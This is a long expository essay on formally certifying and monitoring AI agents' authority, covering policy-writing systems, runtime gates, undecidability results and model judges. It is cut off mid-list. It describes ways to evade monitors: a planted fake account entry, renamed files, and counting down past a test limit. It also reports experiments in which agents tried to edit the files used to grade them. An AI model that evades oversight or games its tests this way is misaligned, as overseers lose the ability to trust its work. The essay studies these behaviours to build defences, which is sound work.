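The EU's AI Act of 2024 turns one of its legal rules into a condition a machine can check. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with *systemic risk*, which roughly means the risk that a highly capable model will cause serious harm on a large scale. Article 51 presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" that put it in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

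A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion weights takes 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 16 trillion tokens, just below the 10²⁵ threshold, and 1.02 × 10²⁵ to train on 17 trillion, just above it. The extra trillion tokens are unlikely to make the model much more dangerous. Developers can also improve a model without adding to the training total, by using better training data or letting the model compute for longer before it answers.

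The Act has procedures for correcting these errors. Under Article 52, a provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics, and the Commission accepts or rejects its arguments. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of users and results on capability tests. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can change the threshold itself as technology develops.

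The threshold of 10²⁵ training operations determines who has to come forward and who has to make the argument, but officials make the final judgement. A cryptographic proof could, in principle, certify that a training run stayed under the threshold, but not that a particular model is an exception.

### Letting a language model write the conditions

Writing conditions by hand takes time, and an agent's tasks change from one request to the next. Two research systems therefore use a language model to write new conditions for each task, and ordinary fixed code enforces them.

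*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes a system called Conseca. A model receives the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and information the developer trusts, such as the user's list of email addresses. It returns a condition for each tool, with a reason in plain English. The model never sees incoming emails or other untrusted text, so a stranger can't influence the conditions that way.

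One of their examples shows how an instruction can lose its meaning in translation. The user asks the agent to read work emails and "respond to any that are urgent". The model's policy lets the agent send an email only if, among other things, the subject line contains the lower-case letters "urgent". The agent could therefore send a colleague a reply with the subject line "Not urgent: lunch", but not one with "URGENT: server down".

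Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks with five trials each. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none with a fixed policy that blocked every change to files or emails. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one that told the agent to do what urgent emails asked. These are early results from a small set of invented tasks and a single planted request.

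A policy written by a model can be only as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants and what the task requires. The model also can't write a precise policy for a request such as "carry out the tasks in my manager's email", because it sees no untrusted text, such as the email.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, address the second limitation by letting the policy change as the agent learns more. A model writes the first policy from the user's request and later proposes updates, which may draw on emails and web pages. An *SMT solver*, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a logical formula, then looks for an action that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. Writing A(P) for the actions that policy P allows, the system applies an update automatically only if

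A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Attenuation guarantees this same relation for macaroons. Any other update needs approval, even one that removes ten permissions and adds one. If the agent's task is to buy paper, a stranger's email might lead the model to propose adding gift cards, but the solver would flag the change. However, the guarantee depends on the starting policy. If the model had begun by allowing "any item from A", the gift cards would have needed no update.

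Shi and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo, which tests agents against prompt injection in simulated banking, travel and office tasks. The agent and the policy writer both used GPT-4o.

| Who controls the policy | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No policy | 39.9% |
| The model writes one policy at the start | 2.5% |
| The model also updates it, with every widening approved | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every widening | 0% |

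The third row is Progent's headline result. Shi and colleagues chose that setting to represent a careless user who approves everything, so the solver's check blocked nothing. The 1.0 per cent is therefore evidence that the model writes good policies, with help from a hand-written rule allowing harmless read-only tools. The solver's check can block an update only if the user is willing to refuse it. Only 6 per cent of updates needed approval, so asking a person to review each of those may be practical.

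Attacks succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time with each of the other models the researchers tried as policy writers. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent without any hand-written rules. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think people would also struggle with these unless they already knew which tools to trust. Hand-written rules that used this knowledge reduced the rate to zero.

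These tests measure the results of a translation rather than its accuracy. Shi and colleagues counted successful attacks and completed tasks, but did not compare each policy with a correct formal version of the request. A policy could therefore allow far too much and still score well if no attack used the extra permissions. The AgentDojo and ASB tests also assume that the user's request is honest and exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as a supplier's web page that leads the Leeds agent to choose overpriced paper.

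*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) compares both systems and proposes a common way to analyse them. It defines a security game, much like the one for signatures, in which an attacker tries to make an AI system produce a result that violates a predicate φ. The predicate is true when a result is helpful and harmless. Designers can split φ into parts and reason about each separately. But the paper also states that nobody can define correctness or usefulness algorithmically for complex general-purpose systems. A proof in this framework would take φ as given, so somebody would still have to translate the legal rule into φ.

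### Agreement about what code means

The code's meaning may still be ambiguous after the company has settled on a predicate. Grimmelmann (2019) argues in *All smart contracts are ambiguous* that this meaning depends on social agreement, because a program is a string of symbols that has no effect until people agree on the rules of the language it is written in.

His simplest example is the expression 3/2 in the programming language Python. Version 2.7.15 drops the fraction and gives 1, while version 3.7.1 gives 1.5. Suppose the Leeds programmer divides the £5,000 cap equally among three suppliers by writing 5000/3. The older version sets each supplier's limit at £1,666 and the newer one at about £1,666.67, so an order for £1,666.50 passes only under the newer version.

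Blockchains have the same problem on a larger scale. In 2017, Bitcoin's users disagreed about how large a block of transactions could be, and the network split in two. A 32-megabyte block is now valid on Bitcoin Cash but not on Bitcoin. Grimmelmann argues that no technical fact determines which rule is correct, and that each is correct for the community that accepts it.

Agreement about what a program means is arguably far more stable than agreement about statutes, and Grimmelmann accepts much of this argument. He writes that competent programmers will agree on what a simple program means, and that smart contracts may turn out to be more predictable than legal ones. In *The Structure and Legal Interpretation of Computer Programs* (2023), he adds that programming languages are comparatively precise because their only function is to give commands to a computer.

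A programmer can remove the ambiguity in 5000/3 by naming the version of Python, just as Gabbay's certificate identifies the compiler. Anyone can then run the code and get the same answer. But in *Van Buren*, the judges had the full text of the statute and still disagreed about what it meant, and naming a version would not have settled that dispute.

But stable code can still be wrong. Grimmelmann's later essay distinguishes three possible meanings of a program: what it does on a particular computer, what it would do on a computer that works properly, and what it would do on a working computer if the program also had no bugs. Suppose a cash machine with sound hardware pays out $1,000 to anyone who holds down a certain six buttons. On the first two accounts, that payout is part of the program's meaning. It counts as a bug only because people have some idea of what a cash machine is for.

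When the Leeds check accepts the gift cards, the hardware works, the Python version is correct, and the code runs as written. Whether accepting them is a bug depends on what the company wanted the check to do.

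## Why a precise "never" still cannot always be certified

Suppose the Leeds company has reduced part of its rule to an exact prohibition: the agent must never order from anyone except A, B or C. The purchasing server can check a single order against that list almost instantly. But the agent may also write a new reordering script, and the company may want proof that the script will never order from D before letting it run unattended for a year. No system of checkable proofs can provide that proof for every script that never orders from D, even though the rule is exact.

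### Rules that a finite record can settle

Computer scientists treat a program's run as a sequence of steps that may go on forever, and they classify rules by what it takes to show that a run broke them.

A *safety property* forbids something, and a finite record is enough to show that it happened. Once the log contains an order to D, nothing the agent does later can undo the breach. Write σ for a run, σ[..*i*] for its first *i* steps and Γ for the set of runs that obey the rule. Then Γ is a safety property if

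whenever σ ∉ Γ, there is an *i* such that σ[..*i*]τ ∉ Γ for every continuation τ.

"Safety" is a technical term here, and the forbidden act may be as harmless as buying mops.

A *liveness property* requires something to happen eventually, such as "every request for supplies leads to an order". However long a request has waited, the agent may still place the order later, so no finite record can prove a breach. Adding a deadline of 30 days turns the rule into a safety property, because a log that covers the 30 days after a request and contains no order for it proves a breach.

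Some rules concern how an agent's behaviour would differ between possible runs. Suppose a company forbids its agent to let supplier A's confidential prices influence what it writes to supplier B, and the agent tells B that £4 is too much for a ream of paper. The agent may have based that on A's price or just on the office budget. To find out, the company would need to know what the agent would have written if A's price had been different, and the log of the actual run doesn't contain that.

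An exact version of "never exceed your authority" is a safety property, meaning it requires that something never happens. An agent could satisfy it by buying nothing, so the company also needs a liveness property, which requires that the office eventually gets its supplies.

### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000, Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and can only halt the program before a breach. He proved that it can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

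- The monitor sees one run, so it can't enforce a rule that compares that run with others.
- The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a breach now in the hope that the program will put it right later.
- The monitor has to reject a bad run after a finite time, so it can't wait to discover that something never happens.

A monitor can sometimes enforce a stricter rule instead. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending any message after it reads a file. If the company applied this rule to A's price list, the agent couldn't pass A's prices to B in a message, but it also couldn't ask B about a late delivery.

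Even some safety properties are impossible for a monitor of this kind to enforce. One example is "No request waits more than 30 days", because a pending request keeps waiting after the monitor halts the agent on day 30.

A monitor that halts an agent at its first step enforces every prohibition that allows the agent to do nothing, so enforcement alone is a weak requirement. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies a *runtime gate*, which examines each action an AI agent proposes and allows or blocks it. Ray also requires that the gate not interfere with any run that complies with the rule. A gate can enforce a rule without such interference exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can determine, from the record so far, whether the next action would break it. This theorem assumes that the gate receives correct answers to any factual question in the rule.

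Ray's example of a rule that fails this test is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". Once the gate lets a payment through, it can't recall the money if no confirmation arrives. If it blocks the payment, it may be blocking one that would have been confirmed.

### A machine that catches the desks

Schneider describes enforceable rules using a *security automaton*, a machine with a set of states and instructions for moving between them. If no instruction covers the program's next step, the monitor stops it. To apply the earlier idea of a daily total for each supplier, the machine has to remember *v*(*s*), the amount ordered from supplier *s* that day:

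1. At the start of the day, set every *v*(*s*) to 0.
2. If an order for *a* pounds from *s* would keep *v*(*s*) + *a* below 1,500, allow it and add *a* to *v*(*s*).
3. If the order carries the manager's approval, allow it and add *a* to *v*(*s*).
4. Block any other order and leave *v*(*s*) unchanged.

The machine allows the first desk but blocks the other three unless the manager approves them.

The machine needs only 1,501 states for each supplier if prices are in whole pounds, because it can treat all totals of £1,500 or more alike. But it does need arithmetic, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, points out that some of the simplest logics for rules about the past can't add up numbers.

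Memory doesn't help with the gift cards if the machine still receives only suppliers and amounts. The paper and the gift cards both produce the input "A, £900", so a machine that would allow the paper in a given state would also allow the gift cards in that state.

### A script that solves a puzzle first

A monitor checks steps as they happen, but the company wanted to clear the reordering script before running it. Pérez-Acle's preprint *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) considers a checker that reads a program's code and decides whether to approve it. The checker can run for any length of time, but it must support each approval with a *certificate*, which is finite evidence that a mechanical procedure can verify. Pérez-Acle proves that if such a system certifies every program that never performs a forbidden act, it also certifies some that do.

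The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a program does stop, running it for long enough will confirm this. But no procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it never stops. If one could, running it alongside the program would always settle whether the program stops.

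Now take any program M and write this script:

1. Run M without placing any orders.
2. If M stops, order from D.

The script orders from D exactly when M stops, so it is harmless exactly when M runs forever. A system that certified every harmless script, and no others, could therefore confirm that M never stops for every M that runs forever, which is impossible. Pérez-Acle takes this construction from earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues.

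Such a script can look ordinary. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Suppose Pérez-Acle's script checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and orders from D if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The script is harmless exactly if the conjecture is true. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. The script passed every test of up to a million steps, but a certificate that it never orders from D would prove the conjecture.

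The Goldbach script illustrates the theorem but doesn't prove it. If someone proves the conjecture, a checker could certify the script, but the halting argument guarantees that the checker would still fail to certify some other safe scripts.

### What evidence can confirm

For each of three kinds of rule, Pérez-Acle uses the same method to ask whether evidence can confirm every breach and whether it can confirm every case of compliance.

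| Rule | Example | Can evidence confirm every breach? | Can evidence confirm all compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Never order from D | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | Publish the same report whichever of two secrets the script receives | No | No |
| Response | Answer every request eventually | No | No |

Running the script long enough reveals any breach of a prohibition, but a breach of confidentiality can be harder to confirm. Suppose the secret is 0 or 1. If it is 0, the script publishes "done" immediately. If it is 1, the script runs M and publishes "done" only if M stops. The script leaks the secret exactly when M runs forever, so confirming every leak would require confirming, for every program that never stops, that it never stops. This result assumes that the observer sees what the script publishes but not how long it takes, since the delay might reveal the secret.

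A rule that every request must get an answer has a similar problem. If the script answers requests only after M stops, it breaks the rule exactly when M runs forever. Compliance is no easier to confirm, because a thousand answered requests don't show that the next one will get an answer.

The three results follow a general pattern. Let C be either the programs that obey a rule about visible behaviour or the programs that break it. Evidence can confirm every member of C, and nothing else, exactly when a machine can list a set ℬ of finite records such that

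C = {*p* : the behaviour of *p* extends some record in ℬ}.

The scripts that order from D meet this condition, because a machine can list every finite record that contains such an order, but the scripts that never order from D don't. A script that does nothing never orders from D, but another script might do nothing for a year and then order from D. Until that order, the two scripts have identical records.

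Pérez-Acle suggests writing rules that a program satisfies by visibly doing something. One such rule is "Send the manager a list of suppliers before ordering anything", since a record of the message followed by the first order shows that the program complied. But such a rule can't replace the prohibition, because a program could send the list and still order from D.

Adding more approval rules doesn't remove the gap either. For any certification system that never approves a harmful script, Pérez-Acle builds a harmless script that the system can't approve. The script searches for a certificate of its own harmlessness and orders from D if it finds one. If a certificate existed, the script would find it and order from D, so the system would have approved a harmful script. So there is no certificate, the search never ends, and the script never orders anything. Its code is only a fixed amount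 longer than the system's verification program. If the company adds a special rule to approve this script, the same construction produces another harmless script that the enlarged system can't approve.

### What a time limit costs

The company could limit every script to T steps, then run each one in a sandbox, an isolated environment where orders have no effect, to check whether it places an order with D. A time limit also makes confidentiality and response decidable, provided the response rule covers a fixed number of requests.

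But no checker that is always right can be much faster than the sandbox on every script. A script can run the checker on its own code, then order from D if the checker approves and do nothing if it refuses. If the checker finishes in time for the script to act on the verdict, the verdict is wrong.

Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers in this way with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the whole run took T + 1 steps and was right every time. The other seven, including one that simulated half the run, were wrong at every limit about the scripts written to defeat them.

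Real computers have finite memory, so for any question about what their programs will do, some procedure can find the answer, but it may take too long to be useful. A program with *m* bits of memory must stop or start repeating itself within 2ᵐ steps, and a checker that is always correct needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps in the worst case. For 300 bits, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

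These theorems concern the worst case. To study typical cases, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of between 4 and 24 instructions. About 1.6 per cent were unsafe, meaning they eventually performed the forbidden act. Among unsafe 24-instruction programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2 per cent and a 32-step test missed 0.2 per cent. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. These figures exclude programs whose long-run behaviour the analysis couldn't determine.

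Longer tests did not remove all the errors for confidentiality. At every test length from 64 steps upwards, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of compliant programs, depending on program length. Pérez-Acle examined the programs wrongly rejected by tests of 1,024 and 4,096 steps and found that all of them published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so one run was ahead of the other wherever the test stopped.

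Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". This is reassuring about accidents but less so about AI agents, because random strings of instructions are a poor guide to the scripts an agent would write, and a stranger who plants instructions in an email is an adversary. The stranger doesn't need an unsolved problem in mathematics to evade a test. One of Pérez-Acle's simple templates counts down from a chosen number before it performs the forbidden act. Starting from 63, it acts at step 129, just after a 128-step test has ended.

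### Approving only what the company can check

The company doesn't need a verdict on every possible script. Let P be the set of all permitted scripts and O the scripts that the company needs to admit. A checker can do its job by admitting a set A that includes everything in O and nothing forbidden:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

Pérez-Acle's *admission theorem* shows when this is possible. A checker that always reaches a verdict exists exactly when some set A between O and P has a membership test that always finishes. If the checker may never reach a verdict on some scripts, it is enough that evidence can confirm every member of A. But if O contains every harmless script, no checker of either kind exists.

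The Leeds company might need only scripts that fill in a fixed form with a supplier from the list, an item, a quantity and a date. A checker can recognise these immediately and reject everything else. It will also reject many harmless scripts, but the agent can often rewrite these to fit the form.

Similarly, the eBPF verifier in the Linux operating system admits extensions to the system's core only when it can prove them safe. *Proof-carrying code* instead requires each program to come with its own safety proof, which the receiving computer checks.

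Simple lists can rule out many safe models. Pérez-Acle classified every possible model of a few small sizes and compared the results with a crude rule that admits a model only if the forbidden act appears nowhere in it. The rule admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five.

### Whether a permission can ever leak

The company may face the same difficulty when it tries to predict who could gain a permission. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents a computer's permissions as a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is something it might act on, and each cell lists the row's rights over the column. A fixed set of commands changes the table. For example, one command may allow a file's owner to let somebody else read the file, and another may create a new file.

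A right *leaks* when a command puts it in a cell that didn't already contain it. This can be harmless, as when an owner shares a file on purpose. But the Leeds company might want to know whether any sequence of commands could give its agent the right to edit the supplier list.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer such questions for every set of commands and every starting table. Their proof uses the table to simulate a computer. A chain of users, each owning the next, represents the computer's memory cells. Each user's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell, and one user's rights also record the computer's current state. Each step of the computation becomes a command. A chosen right then leaks exactly when the computation reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for every computation whether it will reach that state.

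Restricted systems are easier:

- If every command makes only one change to the table, an algorithm can decide whether a right will leak. Harrison and colleagues called such systems "not terribly realistic", and in their own example, creating a file takes two changes because somebody must also become its owner. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the original analysis of how hard this case is.
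- If no command can create new users or files, the question is decidable, but answering it may take impractically long.
- According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a particular system in 1976 for which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size.

Harrison and colleagues concluded that designers must work with restricted systems or examine individual cases. The Leeds company could give only the finance director the right to edit the supplier list and provide no command that passes that right on, which would make the answer to its question obvious. Attenuated tokens simplify the problem in a similar way, since passing one on never widens the authority it grants.

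Ray finds a similar boundary for the rules themselves. If the rules may use two counters that go both up and down, no algorithm can always determine whether a set of rules could ever block anything. An algorithm does exist for a class of rules, including spending caps, whose totals only rise. Ray also cites a 2023 result by Glukhov and colleagues that censoring text by its meaning is undecidable in general.

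### Blocking an act instead of clearing a program

With a gate on orders, the Goldbach script can search indefinitely, and the purchasing server will refuse any order the script tries to place with D. The server only has to check each order as it arrives, whereas a certificate has to cover everything the script might ever do. The company therefore doesn't need to know whether the script will ever attempt an order from D to guarantee that none reaches D through the server.

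Researchers are building gates of this kind for AI agents. *VIGIL* (2026) turns the written instructions for an agent's skills into rules about the order of its actions, such as requiring a particular check before an act. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that checks tool calls while the language model is still generating them, so it may detect a breach before the call runs. *SoK* considers advance verification of a whole system that contains a large language model impractical at present, and recommends monitoring as a complement.

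Blocking can cause problems that advance approval would avoid. The script might cancel a contract with A and then try to replace it with one from D, and the gate would stop the new contract after the old one had been cancelled. An agent may also respond to a refusal by trying something else. Ray ran the same 389 test cases with and without a gate that relied on a small language model's judgement. An attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 cases, and only with it in 5.

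### What the gate must be able to see

Schneider's monitor has to observe every relevant step, be able to stop it, and be protected from changes by the program. If the Leeds agent can also order by email or pay by card on D's website, those orders will bypass a gate on the purchasing server. If the agent can change the gate's memory, it can reset the day's total before ordering each desk.

The gate also needs enough information about each action. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five general rules, such as "no payment without earlier approval", on recorded runs of AI agents. On AgentDojo, the rules flagged 70.1 per cent of successful attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. None of the 6,899 recorded runs contained an approval, so the payment rule simply flagged payments.

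In two of the banking runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. The recipient's account number appears among the past transactions in the honest run, but only in an email in the attack. A gate that checks only the final payment lacks the information to distinguish the two.

Kekatos and colleagues therefore tried a rule that flags payments to accounts not already in the records. Compared with flagging every payment, this reduced false alarms from 44 to 24 per cent of harmless banking runs, but it also caught fewer of the successful attacks, 70 per cent instead of 79.2. A similar rule could have caught the Leeds gift cards if the gate had a record that the delivery address came only from a stranger's email.

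An attacker can also tamper with the record that the gate relies on. When the researchers planted a line that looked like a genuine account entry, the rule missed 94 per cent of the attacks it had previously caught. They then changed the rule to trust an account number only if it came back from a lookup the agent had actually made. The rule then caught as many attacks as it had without the planted line. It would still fail if an attacker took control of the records being searched.

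Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for each action. The table groups them by what they would tell the Leeds gate.

| What the gate needs to know | Fields | Use in Leeds |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent acts | time | Reset the day's total |
| Who is acting | actor, session | Separate one agent's orders from another's |
| What the action is | tool, action, object, recipient | Check the item and supplier |
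| Where the details came from | source, trust domain | Notice an address taken from an outside email |
| Whether somebody approved it | approval identifier | Match the manager's approval to the right order |
| What it changes | state before, state after | Keep the month's total |

These fields don't help with rules about what text means. Kekatos and colleagues also tried their five rules on R-Judge, where most of the unsafe cases involve problems such as privacy leaks or bad advice. The rules flagged only 23.6 per cent of the unsafe records, along with 16.3 per cent of the safe ones. In Leeds, the gate could record that the agent had emailed supplier B, but a person or an AI model would have to judge whether the email revealed A's prices.

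## Certifying a judgement made by a model or by people

If the records can't show whether an email gave away A's prices, the Leeds company can ask a judge, either a person or an AI model, and have its gate act on the verdict. Cryptography can then protect the verdict like any other data. Write J for the judge, *x* for the material the judge received and *v* for the verdict. The most that a certificate can establish is

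*v* = J(*x*).

The certificate shows which judge gave which verdict on which material. The verdict may still be wrong, and the material may have left out something important.

Judges are still useful because they can apply rules that nobody has managed to write as predicates. Villa and colleagues imagine a user who asks an AI assistant about her next meeting and is told only that it comes after her current one. The answer is correct but useless, and they think only the user could judge that.

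### A model as the judge

The company could set up a certified model judge in five steps:

1. It chooses a model, writes instructions that include the purchasing rule in plain English, and records a commitment to both.
2. When the agent proposes an order, separate software puts together a case file with the order, the employee's request and the month's spending.
3. The model reads the file and answers "within authority" or "outside authority".
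4. Whoever runs the model attaches a proof of inference, or an attestation report that covers the file and the verdict.
5. The purchasing server checks that the evidence matches the approved model, the approved instructions and this order, then acts on the verdict.

A capable model would probably refuse the gift cards if the file showed that a stranger supplied the delivery address. It might also notice that four desks in one day look like a single purchase, and approve the mops if it knew about the burst pipe. But if nobody had recorded the pipe in the file, the model would probably refuse the mops, and the certificate for that refusal would be just as valid.

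The company also has to decide whether the judge should see the stranger's email. The email is the best evidence that something is wrong, but it can also include a line meant for the judge, such as "the manager has already approved this". One compromise is to tell the judge that the address came from an outside email without showing the text.

### Ten violations in 10,000 actions

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 exceed its authority. The judge catches 99 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of proper actions. On average, it flags

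- 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 violations, and
- 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9 proper actions.

The judge flags about 110 actions, of which about 10 are violations. Although the judge is correct 99 per cent of the time, about ten out of eleven flagged actions are proper, because proper actions far outnumber violations. The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on how common violations are.

| Violations per 10,000 actions | Violations flagged | Proper actions flagged | Share of flags that are right |
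|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 92% |

This judge is still useful because the manager can review 110 actions instead of 10,000, and on average it misses only one violation in a hundred. A second judge with the same error rates could reduce the flagged actions to about 11, about 10 of them real violations, if the two judges' errors were independent. The errors of two similar language models probably wouldn't be, since an unusual order that one wrongly flags is likely to be flagged by the other too.

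Now attach a proof to each verdict with a soundness error of 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The probability that a given violation gets through, either because the judge misses it or because someone fakes the proof of an approval that the judge never gave, is at most

1/100 + 2⁻¹²⁸.

The risk differs from 1/100 only in the 39th decimal place. Reducing the proof's chance of error to 2⁻²⁵⁶ would make no practical difference, whereas a judge that missed one violation in 200 would halve the risk. The proof does remove the danger that the model's operator will change its verdicts, which matters if the company doesn't trust the operator.

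The 99 per cent figure may not hold against an attacker either. A stranger can keep rewording an email until the judge makes a mistake. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The company could suspend the agent as soon as the judge flags an action, but that would mean about 110 suspensions in every 10,000 actions, most of them false alarms.

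### A manager's approval of one order

The company can send the flagged orders to the manager and have her sign a separate approval for each. *Governed Individuation*, a 2026 proposal for controlling AI agents that learn while in use, has a useful model for what she should sign. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, let an operator widen an agent's permissions only by signing a record that contains the digest of the current policy, the old and new policies, a reason, the time and a number that nobody has used before. For a single order, the manager could sign

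(order digest, policy digest, decision, reason, time, unique number).

The order digest and unique number guard against altered and repeated orders, as before, and the policy digest stops the agent from using the approval under a different policy. The certificate then establishes that the manager's key signed this decision about this order but, as the Bybit theft showed, not that she understood what she was signing.

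If the person reviewing the mop purchase has the power to approve it and knows the relevant facts, her approval authorises it. A model's verdict only indicates whether the agent already had authority, unless the company has agreed to treat that verdict as its own decision.

But she also has to pay attention. Reviewing 110 flags at two minutes each would take her 3 hours and 40 minutes, and most would be false alarms. If habit led her to clear one in five of the real violations, she and the model together would stop only about 8 of the 10.

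### Governed Individuation

Qin and colleagues are mainly concerned that an agent may learn to get around its limits. At start-up, their system fixes a *seed*, which contains the agent's task, its prohibitions and a ceiling on what it may do. Anyone can check that the seed hasn't changed by recomputing its digest. The agent's memory, skills and even its weights aren't part of the seed, so they can change freely.

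A monitor works out what each proposed action would affect. Write E for the kinds of effect that the monitor finds and G for the kinds that the operator has granted. The gate allows the action if

E ⊆ G.

Qin and colleagues call these "semantic effects" because the monitor ignores the agent's own description of the action. In their experiments, the agent repairs software, and the monitor classifies each action mainly by the file it touches:

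| What the agent does | Effect | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes an ordinary source file | Code fix | Yes |
| Changes a test or its expected results | Test change | No |
| Changes a log | Log change | No |
| Changes a policy or the gate | Policy change | No |
| Reads a key or other secret | Secret access | No |

If the agent edits a test and labels the edit "update value", the monitor still classifies it as a test change. But the researchers had to decide which files count as tests and, acting as the operator, which effects to allow. An agent that replaced good code with bad would pass because the monitor would classify the change as a "code fix", while an agent asked to correct a faulty test would fail.

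The main theorem assumes that the agent can't alter the seed, the gate or the store of operator signatures. It then states that, however the agent learns,

Pr[the agent ever causes an effect outside G] ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃.

Here δ₁ is the probability that the monitor misses a forbidden effect during the run, δ₂ is the probability that something bypasses the gate, and δ₃ is the probability that the cryptography fails. The bound doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so even an agent that has learned entirely the wrong lesson about safety can exceed the ceiling only through one of these three failures. This is an advantage over relying on training, because the company can examine a fixed monitor once instead of re-examining an agent that keeps changing. But δ₃ may be extremely small while δ₁ is large, as with the proof and the judge.

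A second theorem covers new skills that the agent builds from old ones. The monitor can catch combinations such as reading the company's bank details and then emailing them only if it treats the flow of secret data into a message as a separate effect.

Qin and colleagues tested the gate with two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Without the gate, the agents tried to edit the files used to grade them in 27 and 31 per cent of runs. On each model's hardest task, where the system kept reporting that the agent's work was failing, the agent tried in all 12 runs. None of these edits produced a passing result. With the gate, the agents carried out no forbidden edits.

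Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the zero follows from the design and isn't an estimate. The gate and the experiment use the same definition of a forbidden effect, so the result can't show whether that definition matches what an operator would want.

Qin and colleagues' attack on the monitor is more informative. They tried to produce four kinds of forbidden effect, each in eight ways, such as giving a file a second name or opening it only once the program was running. A filter based on names and stated intentions missed 24 of the 32 attempts, and a monitor that worked out the real location of each named file missed 8. A monitor that also watched which files the program opened missed none. Even if the 32 attempts were a random sample of all possible attacks, which they weren't, zero misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 9 per cent. Qin and colleagues accept that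 no monitor can be reliable for every kind of action.

Another experiment tested whether agents could learn the operator's rule from past refusals. Each agent wrote itself a general principle and then proposed fewer forbidden actions in new situations. On Mistral, the rate fell from 34 per cent to zero, though with only seven test situations the improvement wasn't statistically significant. But scrambling the reasons for the refusals worked equally well on Mistral and better on the two other models tested, so the agents seem to have learned caution instead of the rule.

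For the Leeds agent, buying the paper and buying the gift cards might both have the effect "order from a listed supplier". The company could add an effect called "buys something easy to resell", but it would then have to define "easy to resell", which is the same translation problem as before.

### Aegis

*Cryptographic Runtime Governance for Autonomous AI Systems* (Mazzocchetti, 2026) describes Aegis, a related system from the company SPQR Technologies. Aegis seals a policy when the agent first starts. A checking program then compares each proposed output with the policy, and the system publishes the output only with a zero-knowledge "Proof of Conduct". If anyone tampers with the policy, the system shuts down.

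To adjust how it weighs its ethical constraints, the agent must persuade at least three of five validators, which are also AI agents. All five could be misled at once by a shared blind spot, like keyholders who rely on the same screen, and the record of the vote wouldn't reveal that blind spot.

Mazzocchetti claims that the system can never act "outside the law it was born with". In his own tests, however, published behaviour stayed within the policy in only 98.2 per cent of episodes, and he doesn't explain what went wrong in the other 1.8 per cent. An agent without Aegis stayed within the policy 65.7 per cent of the time, but it was a different kind of agent, so Aegis may not account for the whole difference. Aegis also blocked publication in 12.3 per cent of episodes, but we don't know how many of the blocked actions were proper.

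The proofs added about 9.4 milliseconds to each publication, which is encouraging if it holds elsewhere. But the tests were internal, Mazzocchetti founded the company and owns the intellectual property, and he hasn't released the full source code. He writes that independent replication would strengthen the results, and that turning disputed norms into machine-readable constraints remains difficult. Qin and colleagues also tested their own system, but they have released their code and data, so others can repeat the attack on the monitor.

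### Putting the question to a vote

Some blockchain systems leave judgement to people who have money at stake. The best-known example is UMA, which settles bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where users trade shares that pay $1 if a stated event happens. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, and *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describe the process:

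1. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond.
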